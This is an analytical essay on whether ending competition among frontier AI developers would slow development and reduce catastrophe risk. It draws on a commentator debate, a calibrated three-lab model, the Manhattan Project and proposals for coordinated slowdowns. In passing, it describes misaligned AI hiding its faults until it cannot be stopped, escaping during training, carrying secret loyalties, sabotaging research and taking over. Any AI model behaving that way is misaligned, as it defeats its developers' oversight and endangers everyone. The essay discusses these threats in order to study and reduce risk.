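Every frontier developer has had rivals, so nobody has observed what one does without them. A company's response to a limit on all developers would be indirect evidence, because it should welcome the limit if it hurries only because of its rivals and oppose it if it has its own reasons to hurry. In May 2025 Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 race model, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued about this in the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*.

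Barnett argues that AI companies go fast because their leaders think the risk is worth taking, not because they face a coordination problem. He starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction and stops AI development when it is no longer worth the risk. Barnett thinks companies are in much the same position, because if an unsafe system destroys the world, the people who built it die too. They can't push the harm onto others as a polluting factory does. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also be widely shared. In his view, people who want to slow down disagree with company leaders about facts and forecasts.

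Shulman replied that a developer counts only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on its sales while competitors earn margins of 50 percent, so adding slightly to a global risk can look worthwhile. Its competitors then make the same calculation with the overall risk already higher. Shulman doesn't think most companies would want a permanent ban, but he thinks most leaders who expect to build AGI would like to take "a year or two" for safety testing and engineering as they got close, if commercial and geopolitical competition allowed it.

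Barnett answered that leaders such as Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella seem more like ordinary executives who want profits than people trying to control the world. He conceded that companies probably take more risk under competition and that progress would be slower without it, but he disputed that the best pace for society is meaningfully slower than today's.

Barnett's comparison works only if the developer's share of the benefits is about as large as its share of the harm. In a catastrophe, a founder loses one life, like everyone else. If things go well, the founder gets a fortune and perhaps great power, while most people get somewhat higher incomes and better medicine. A gamble can therefore be attractive to the founder and bad for the average person, even if the founder has no competitors.

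Barnett also suggested a test. Companies that wanted collective restraint would lobby for slower progress internationally while going as fast as they could in the meantime, and he knew of no such lobbying. Fourteen months later, the July 2026 statement had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. The four biggest companies added their endorsements in September.

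This is close to what Barnett said he would expect to see if he were wrong. However, most of the signatories were employees, and they asked for tools that could slow AI research, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Endorsing restraint also requires little sacrifice, and a company that is ahead might like a rule that keeps everyone in place. Barnett could add that people came to prefer a different pace because the summer of 2026 changed their estimates of the risk. But on his account, a company that came to prefer a slower pace would slow down, whereas the signatories said that competition prevented this. It would be stronger evidence against him if a company lobbied for a binding law that would hurt it more than its competitors.

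If Shulman is right, ending the race would itself slow development, at least near AGI and among leaders who see the danger. A year or two could matter a great deal. On Gan's illustrative figures, two years of safety research would cut the later hazard to about 13% of what it would otherwise be. Barnett, who is the least worried about the race, thinks companies are already going at roughly the speed they want. If he is right, a developer without rivals would carry on much as before, which is the best reason to doubt that ending the race would reduce the risk.

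### One project instead of several

A merged or government-run project is the clearest practical test of what ending competition would do. Some proposals would bring all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought examines the consequences in a note it describes as rough, and its main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

Without Western competitors, a single project could spend more on safety and could pause between human-level and superhuman AI, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. The government would probably help with security, and thieves would have fewer systems to attack. But the security advantage is uncertain, because a single project would be a more tempting target and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several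 small ones combined.

Ending the competition might change the pace, however. If five companies have equal amounts of computing power, a merged project could carry out a training run five times as large as any of them could alone. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down. Forethought doesn't know which effect would be larger. If the pooled computing power matters more, capabilities would advance faster than before, and the project would reach dangerous levels after fewer months of safety research.

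Forethought points out that going faster could still help if it lengthens the lead over China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains another six by pooling its chips. It can then pause for up to a year near the most dangerous stage without losing the lead. If China also pools its chips and gains six months, the US lead stays at six months and both countries reach that stage six months earlier. A government that set up a centralised project to beat China may also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

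A Western project is therefore only a partial test of ending competition, because one large rival remains. An international project could remove more rivals, depending on who joined. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments for such a project and includes a draft treaty.

The greatest danger that Forethought sees in a single project is a coup or a permanent dictatorship, and that risk has little to do with racing or pace. When there are several projects, competitors have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and they have to sell good AI services to the public to survive. Without competitors, a single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would work closely with the US government, so the two would check each other less. Someone could also more easily give its AI systems a secret loyalty to one person or group, because fewer outside experts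 could detect it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* mentions a more extreme possibility, that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

Careful design could reduce these risks. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to fund political lobbying. But a single project would share power only as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse than sharing that results from several companies competing to survive. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. It also thinks regulation could fix much of the racing between Western companies without centralisation.

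Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but asks how to make a centralised project safer if it happens. Her proposals show what a project without domestic rivals would need before anyone could rely on it to slow down. Its leaders would keep the option of abandoning rapid development, and technical staff as well as managers could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to show that the next stage was safe before starting it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs, and the board would also limit what AI systems could do in automated research. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks wouldn't be assessing their own work.

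The staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a preset list. The reporting thresholds would be well below the level that triggers a pause, to leave time to react. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for urgent messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

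Ending competition would not automatically bring about any of these measures. Several are limits on pace, which a government could impose whether there were five companies or one. A single project would be easier to inspect, but its inspectors would work for the same government that wanted the project to succeed.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project, the single national project that built the first atomic bombs, kept going after the race that had justified it was over.

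The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein and Szilárd urged President Roosevelt in a letter to start an American atomic effort. Roosevelt approved a programme on 9 October 1941, and its annual cost peaked at 0.4 percent of US economic output.

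By June 1942 the Germans had decided against a comparable programme. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), which draws mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, gives three reasons. The bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German effort, couldn't rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

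The American scientists didn't know that Germany had dropped out, and fear of a German bomb continued to drive them. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a scientist on the project, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he promptly resigned. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who did, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. A reader commenting on Belfield's essay says the same information was available to the other scientists at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, in which case ignorance doesn't explain why they stayed.

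Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Of the 46 months between Roosevelt's approval of the bomb project and the bombing of Hiroshima, about 38 came after Germany decided not to pursue a large-scale bomb program.

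The work went on because the war with Japan gave the bomb a new purpose and because the government had already spent a great deal on it. People who have put years into a project also tend to find reasons to finish it. Belfield agrees with the commenter that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it. Secrecy made stopping harder still, because the project's director, Leslie Groves, kept many scientists out of decisions about how to use the bomb, and Rotblat's colleagues never heard his reasons for leaving. Similarly, the American missile build-up didn't slow in 1961 when US intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to America's forty or so.

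Belfield thinks the scientists' fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is speculative, but it fits the project's history, because a supposed race started the work but wasn't needed to keep it going. If AI development works the same way, ending the race after companies have built their data centres and hired their staff would slow development much less than preventing the race would have.

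The analogy has several weaknesses. Belfield chose his cases as warnings and doesn't claim they are typical. He also thinks the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew in 1939. Competition hadn't fully ended in 1944 either, since the United States was still fighting Japan, so the case can't show what happens to a project without an adversary. The government could also withhold information from its scientists, which would be difficult for AI companies that sell their systems to the public and watch each other's releases.

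Apart from the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere, the atomic bomb was dangerous because of what people might do with it. Its makers could finish it and still argue about whether to use it, as Szilárd did in his petition. An AI system could escape during training, before its developer had decided whether to use it. Continuing after the last rival has left could therefore be more dangerous with AI than it was with the bomb.

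## How much risk disappears when the contest is removed in a calibrated model

Competition and pace can both add to the risk. Gan estimates how much each adds, using a model of three companies, which he calls labs, going through the takeoff period at the same time. He set the model's unknown quantities so that it reproduces certain target figures. The most important targets are an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example".

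### From computing power to risk

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff period. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Capability rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on capability research, so four times as many chips double it. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the period the same chips produce progress ten times as fast as at the start.

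At full speed, with half its computing power going to research, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 more to reach the top. Three quarters of the hazard falls in those last 3 months. Halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is short because a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months regardless of its pace, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches each level.

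If a lab that would have gone at full speed finishes a month later, it gains more safety knowledge, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108, but the world is exposed to dangerous systems for longer, which raises the hazard by 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction of 0.083 (the two parts are rounded) the value of a month, and writes it as 8.3 percent a month. That reduction would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

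An additional month is worth less as development slows, because accumulated knowledge has already removed most of the hazard. At a research share of 0.33 percent, another month is worth 0.75 percent.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Suppose each of the three labs has a business worth 1 unit at the end of the takeoff period, and one lab also wins a prize of 3 units for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. If all three finish together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before both rivals has a 55 percent chance.

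A lab will delay for another month if the delay lowers the hazard enough to offset what the lab loses by waiting. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. Its size depends on who decides and whether speed affects the prize.

**Under a common rule**, all the labs wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The only loss is that the money arrives a month later. Gan sets the monthly discount rate r at 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year. If V is the value of a month, the labs as a group gain from waiting when

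V ≥ r = 0.25 percent.

**Without a contest**, each lab decides for itself, but the prize goes to a lab picked by lottery, whatever the finishing order. A lab that waits still loses 0.25 percent. However, it makes only its own frontier safer, and with N equal labs that frontier carries only 1/N of the hazard. The lab therefore waits only if V/N is at least r:

V ≥ Nr = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent.

The difference from the common rule is the hazard externality: a lab's speed endangers the other labs' businesses, and it doesn't count their losses.

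**In a race**, waiting also lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize. Contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), measures how much a head start matters, and Gan's value is 0.075 a month. For one of three level labs, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3 units, the expected loss is 0.05 units. The lab expected 2 units in total, from its own business and a one-in-three chance at the prize, so it loses 2.5 percent. Adding the 0.25 percent for late payment gives 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the safety benefit, V has to be three times as large.

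With π for the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (3 units out of 6, or 0.5), the general formula is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent,

which Gan rounds to 8.3. A racing lab thus turns down any month of delay that removes less than 8.3 percent, while a common rule would accept one that removes only 0.25 percent.

### What the labs then do

Each lab slows down until the value of another month of delay falls to its hurdle, at the point shown in the table. The 37-month figure comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

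| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

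Removing the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, entirely because the labs slow down. They cut their research share from 50 percent to 0.33 percent and take three times as long. They don't become more careful in any other way, and still spend 5 percent on safety. If they kept the old pace after the contest ended, the risk would still be 75 percent.

Cutting research to 0.06 percent of a lab's chips slows it in the model but doesn't halt it permanently, because computing power keeps doubling. It grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06 percent of the lab's computing power is more than its total at the start. It is uncertain whether anyone would keep buying chips at that rate during a slowdown.

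The share of the risk due to the contest depends on what else has already changed. Going from a race to a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, as it might be under a perfect liability law that charged each lab for all the danger it added, risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

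The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it happens first and 20 percent if it happens second, an average of 44 percent. Because AI is less dangerous in this case, labs that no longer compete keep a research share of 5.2 percent instead of 0.33 percent.

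Having fewer labs, but still more than one, lowers the risk moderately. The risk is 81 percent with four or five racing labs and 53 percent with two, which use 11 percent of their computing power for research. Each new lab in this model adds its own chips, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources. A lone lab has no rival and takes the whole hazard into account, so its hurdle is the same as under a common rule.

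### Calmer development at the same speed

Developers freed from competition might spend more on safety without slowing down. The closest case in Gan is a version of the model in which every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, but faces no other restrictions. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on pace, it falls to 4.1 percent.

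The labs in this version are still racing, which is part of the problem. Extra safety research makes the work less dangerous, so another month of delay removes less risk, and the labs speed up. They raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remains after the safety share, and leave nothing for customers.

The paper gives no figure for labs that stop racing, spend more on safety and keep the old pace, but its equations are enough to calculate one. If the labs give 50 percent to research and 25 percent to safety, safety knowledge builds up 1.6 times as fast as during the race, and the chance of catastrophe is about 46 percent. If they give safety 45 percent and leave only 5 percent for customers, knowledge builds up twice as fast as during the race. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 32 percent for full-speed development with learning at that rate.

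So a developer that stayed at full speed and put nearly everything else into safety would still face more than twice the risk of labs that slowed down without a contest and spent nothing extra on safety. But that slowdown takes three more years. If the world can delay by only one year, the best common rule leaves a 47 percent risk. Quintupling the safety share at an unchanged pace does about as well with no delay.

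This comparison depends on an assumption about how safety research works. In Gan's formula, half of the usual learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. If learning depended only on time, a larger share wouldn't reduce the risk. If learning grew in proportion to the share, a 25 percent share would reduce the risk far more.

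The source of the extra computing power also matters. In the 46 percent case, it comes from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, examines this choice. Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking them from customers leaves the dates of those capabilities unchanged.

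### One careful lab, an audited race and shared findings

One lab's restraint achieves little in the model. If a single lab cuts its research to the common-rule share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs. The rivals slow because each now expects to win the prize about half the time and so has more to lose. If one lab accepts a milder limit of 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three accept it.

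A joint promise isn't enough either, unless someone enforces it. At the common-rule pace, another month of delay removes 0.25 percent of the hazard, but a lab deciding for itself would accept that delay only if it removed at least 8.3 percent, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

The White House Accord leaves every lab free to choose its research share, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, and wouldn't even if its terms became law. It could still lower the risk if its audits led labs to do more or better safety research. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the pace stayed the same, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would raise their research share to 61 percent, and risk would fall only to 66 percent. The model leaves out the direct effects of audits, such as an inspector finding a dangerous system and getting the lab to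 withdraw it, so it may underestimate how much the accord can lower risk.

In the model, open source works as well as a common rule. Open source here means that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, which ends the contest. A lab that does more research makes every lab arrive sooner and raises the danger everywhere by the same proportion, so it has to weigh the whole hazard against the whole benefit. Its hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, and the labs' combined pace slows to what it would be under a common rule.

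In actual releases, however, a company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed that part up. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign developers. Because he interprets the danger as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), his model omits what criminals might do with published capabilities. The result is a reason to study why secrecy makes labs hurry, but hardly a reason to publish everything immediately.

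### How much of the answer comes from the inputs

The model's results depend heavily on several inputs. One of them, the 75 percent risk, is a judgement. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the same figure, but for a world with almost no dedicated safety effort. It puts the risk at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work.

The strength of the contest wasn't measured either. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then worked out how strongly the prize would have to depend on a head start for that to be their best choice. Impatience and the hazard externality explain 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, and the remaining 7.5 are attributed to the contest. Any other reason for speed, such as a founder's ambition or pressure from investors, would be counted in the contest's share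 too. The 91 percent therefore can't be evidence that competition is what makes real companies move fast.

When Gan varies the other inputs one at a time, removing the contest first still closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. But the model behaves differently if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Lingering at each level is then so dangerous that no contest sensitivity makes 50 percent research a stable choice. The labs go either very slowly or as fast as they can, and with the original sensitivity they race at 95 percent.

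A more serious limitation is that each lab in the model fixes its speed in advance. A real company could move quickly through the early, safer months and slow down near the end, where most of the danger is, or it could respond to a rival that was pulling ahead. With fixed shares, much of the extra time from a slowdown goes to the early levels, so the delays required in the model may be far longer than those a well-timed slowdown would require.

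The labs in the model also ignore deaths outside the company and the income they earn from customers along the way. Counting the deaths would slow them down. Counting the income could speed them up or slow them down, since a slowdown frees chips for paying customers but delays better products that they might pay more for. Finally, the model assumes that the danger stops at the end of the takeoff period because a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continued, total risk would be higher at every pace.

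### What happens if the labs think the risk is lower

In the model, everyone knows how dangerous AI is. If the labs underestimate the danger, they have less reason to slow down when the contest ends. Gan doesn't separate what labs believe from what is true, so the calculation here extends his model and isn't a result of his paper. It assumes that all the labs share the same belief and underestimate the hazard by the same proportion at every capability level. It tests whether labs already at full speed would want to slow down.

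1. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The value of a month at full speed is 0.083, which is about 6 percent of that. The value is proportional to the hazard, so it stays at 6 percent of whatever hazard the labs believe in.
2. Without a contest, the hurdle is 0.0075. The labs slow down only if they think the hazard at full speed is above 0.0075 / 0.06, or 0.125.
3. A hazard of 0.125 is a probability of 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12 percent. Labs that put the risk below this keep going at full speed even though the race is over.
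4. Under a common rule, or with a single lab, the hurdle is 0.0025. The same steps give a hazard of 0.042 and a probability of about 4 percent.

Gan reports that his model can't be fitted to a 50 percent research share if the assumed risk is below the first threshold, which is more exactly 11.8 percent. When the contest is removed first, its share of the gap is 69 percent at an assumed risk of 25 percent and 35 percent at 15 percent, and it falls to zero as the risk approaches the threshold.

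The next table shows what labs with different beliefs about the risk would choose, and the resulting chance of catastrophe if full-speed development actually carries a 75 percent risk. The entries for beliefs of 10 and 25 percent are approximate because they are partly interpolated from Gan's results.

| Believed risk at full speed | No contest: takeoff period | No contest: actual risk | Common rule: takeoff period | Common rule: actual risk |
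|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 months or less | 75% or more | 18 months or less | 75% or more |
| 10% | 18 months or less | 75% or more | 34 months | 38% |
| 25% | 33 months | 40% | 48 months | 17% |
| 75% | 55 months | 12% | 69 months | 6% |

When labs believe the risk is 10 percent, ending the contest achieves nothing, while a common rule adds 16 months and halves the actual risk. The rule takes into account the danger the labs create for each other, even though they are no more worried than before. It helps even when the people who set it greatly underestimate the danger, provided they don't think it is below about 4 percent.

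Many experts' estimates fall between those two thresholds. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent. A quarter said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and they may be more or less worried than the rest.

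Most surveys don't ask about full-speed development, so the answers can't go straight into the model. If they could, at least half the researchers would carry on at full speed after the contest ended. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quotes the wording of a similar large survey, which asks whether future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 5 percent and still think an unrestrained takeoff would be much riskier. Gan makes the same point about unconditional forecasts.

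In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. The 10 percent figure is again between the thresholds, but it excludes any loss of control that kills fewer people.

Individual researchers at AI companies have given higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). His estimate is the closest to Gan's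 condition, and a lab run by him would slow down dramatically once it had no rivals.

The thresholds also depend on how patient the labs are. A discount rate of 3 percent a year is low for a technology company with impatient investors. At 12 percent a year, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 39 percent without a contest and 15 percent under a common rule or for a single lab. A single lab whose managers put the risk at 10 percent would then go at full speed.

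The same calculation gives two explanations for a fast industry. The labs could put the risk at 75 percent and race because the prize is so sensitive to a head start, or they could put it at about 12 percent and not be racing for a prize. Both explanations produce the 50 percent research share that Gan assumed. The first is close to Shulman's view of AI companies and the second to Barnett's, and the pace alone can't show which is right. Knowing what the heads of the companies believe about the risk at full speed would help, but a survey of researchers doesn't reveal that.

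## What a coordinated slowdown adds, and what it costs

A coordinated slowdown leaves the rivals in place and gives them all more time. In Gan's model, extra time automatically produces safety knowledge, but in practice people have to use the time well and deal with any problems that arise during the delay.

### What people could do with the time

Carlsmith wants to use the time mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he expects AI systems to do much of the work. A slowdown would therefore have to leave those systems enough computing power. Some people distrust that plan and would rather make human researchers smarter first, but Carlsmith expects biological methods for this to take more than a decade.

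Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a few months probably wouldn't be enough. A misaligned system might understand its situation well enough to hide the problem until nobody can stop it, so developers can't count on noticing each failure and fixing it. He also expects them to abandon and repeat some training runs. Repeating four three-month runs would take a year on its own.

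Evaluators need time as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) points out that nobody can yet reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability. Governments would need time to hire inspectors and write rules for them. Companies could also use the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company trains one. If securing the data centres takes a year, it's safer to do that before training the system.

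### Why a late month may be worth more than an early one

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time from a slowdown to come near the end of the takeoff period, because each step is more dangerous then and researchers have more capable AI assistants.

Bostrom adds that safety researchers learn faster once they have the actual system to study. Before AGI exists, they can work only on weaker systems and theory, and he assumes moderate safety progress. After it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, he assumes weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier rate, and very slow progress after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then slow down before wide deployment.

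Suppose a year of research cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent before AGI exists and by 40 percent afterwards. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year's delay would lower it to 47.5 percent before AGI exists, or to 30 percent afterwards. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it's best to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause.

This works only if developers can stop at the right moment, and Scher and colleagues think developers might overshoot it. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a government has to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them, which is much more intrusive. The AI Futures Project also worries that a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has automated coding when more dangerous systems arrive.

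A sensible compromise is to practise early and save most of the delay for later. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but they all favour trying moderate limits immediately, so that officials and companies learn how to run them. They are confident that aggressive limits should begin roughly when AI automates coding. Their median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

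### Four ways to slow the US frontier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four measures that the US government could impose on American companies, beginning with the simplest.

The government could start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it is to make companies use their chips only to serve customers and leave the rest idle, so that auditors have only one thing to check. But companies could still generate training data for use after the pause, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. A strict version would also stop safety research that needs many chips. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

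A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies could use the remaining 5 percent to develop stronger models. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check the shares, and the government would adjust them after measuring how fast capabilities were rising.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and nearly all of its code. A company that secretly used its safety research chips to improve its models would then have to share the gains with its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that the published work advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, for a total of 10 percent. In Gan's model, a 10 percent limit on all three labs cuts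 the risk from 75 to 52 percent even without extra safety research.

A company could evade the rule by selling model access to an outside firm and buying back the output as training data, so the rule would have to ban that. Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because a company might keep its best code out of experiments it must publish. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5 percent safety share and raise it once the arrangement works. A constant limit on research also adds most of its months early, when they are worth least, as in Gan's model.

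The government could restrict which models assist AI research instead of limiting chips. For example, it could allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new generation of models appeared every three months, researchers would get help only from models three generations old, but the rule would change little if a generation took three years. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect on them. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

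Auditors would have to look at what a company's models were doing and decide which tasks counted as AI research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposals points out that it's also hard to define when training ends. If every small update restarts the nine months, companies can't fix faults in the models they rely on, but if updates don't count, a company can keep improving an "old" model. The reader also worries that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use.

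The AI Futures Project prefers to cap risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would require the average estimate to stay below a limit. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, a limit on computing power would let the company continue slowly with that model, while a risk cap would push it to withdraw the model. A company could also earn permission to advance by choosing a safer but less efficient design.

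Assessors who can produce trustworthy numbers for the cap are hard to find. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has published a report on the risks at several companies, but it does not include numerical estimates of the kind the cap needs. Companies would press assessors for lower figures. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later.

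All of these measures need inspectors whom companies can't turn away. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, and commenters on the proposals warn that a company could withdraw such access just when a finding would stop a training run. Bank examiners' legal right of entry would be a better model.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down. One critical reader replies that no existing statute mentions training runs or shares of computing power. The same reader says that writing a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months and that an enforceable law would take four to six years. Another reader answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both could be right, because a law passed in days still needs an agency with trained inspectors, which is a good reason to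 prepare before an emergency.

### Does 1 percent a month add up?

The AI Futures Project's example of a risk cap starts from the full-speed figures that Gan borrowed: an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk, which in this example is the risk of irreversible AI takeover. The cap could lower that risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would average a risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

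The arithmetic works only if the takeoff period hardly gets longer:

1. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51.
2. Three companies at 1 percent a month add about 0.03 a month.
3. At that rate the hazard reaches 0.51 after 17 months, which is about as long as the full-speed takeoff.

If the companies took a year longer, or 30 months altogether, the same monthly risk would add up to a total of 59 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company would have to average about 0.57 percent a month, compared with about 2.6 percent at full speed. The example therefore describes companies that are much safer each month but take no extra time.

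This calculation treats the three companies' risks as separate. If all three would fail together for the same reason, a risk of 1 percent a month would add up to only 26 percent over 30 months. The AI Futures Project also expects less danger in the early months, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average.

Even the lower figures are extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14 chances in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. Nobody has measured the 75 or the 40 percent, so the example shows how a cap might work but is not evidence that it would reach 40 percent.

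### Ten years, or several decades

The AI Futures Project estimates that a domestic slowdown might last about a year before China caught up. An international one could last much longer. The project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Companies publish nearly everything about their AI research, which lets outsiders find faults and lets competitors catch up. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo exempting model weights. Development pauses in the mid-2030s at AI systems that outperform top human experts, so people can use them to work on alignment before anyone builds stronger ones. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

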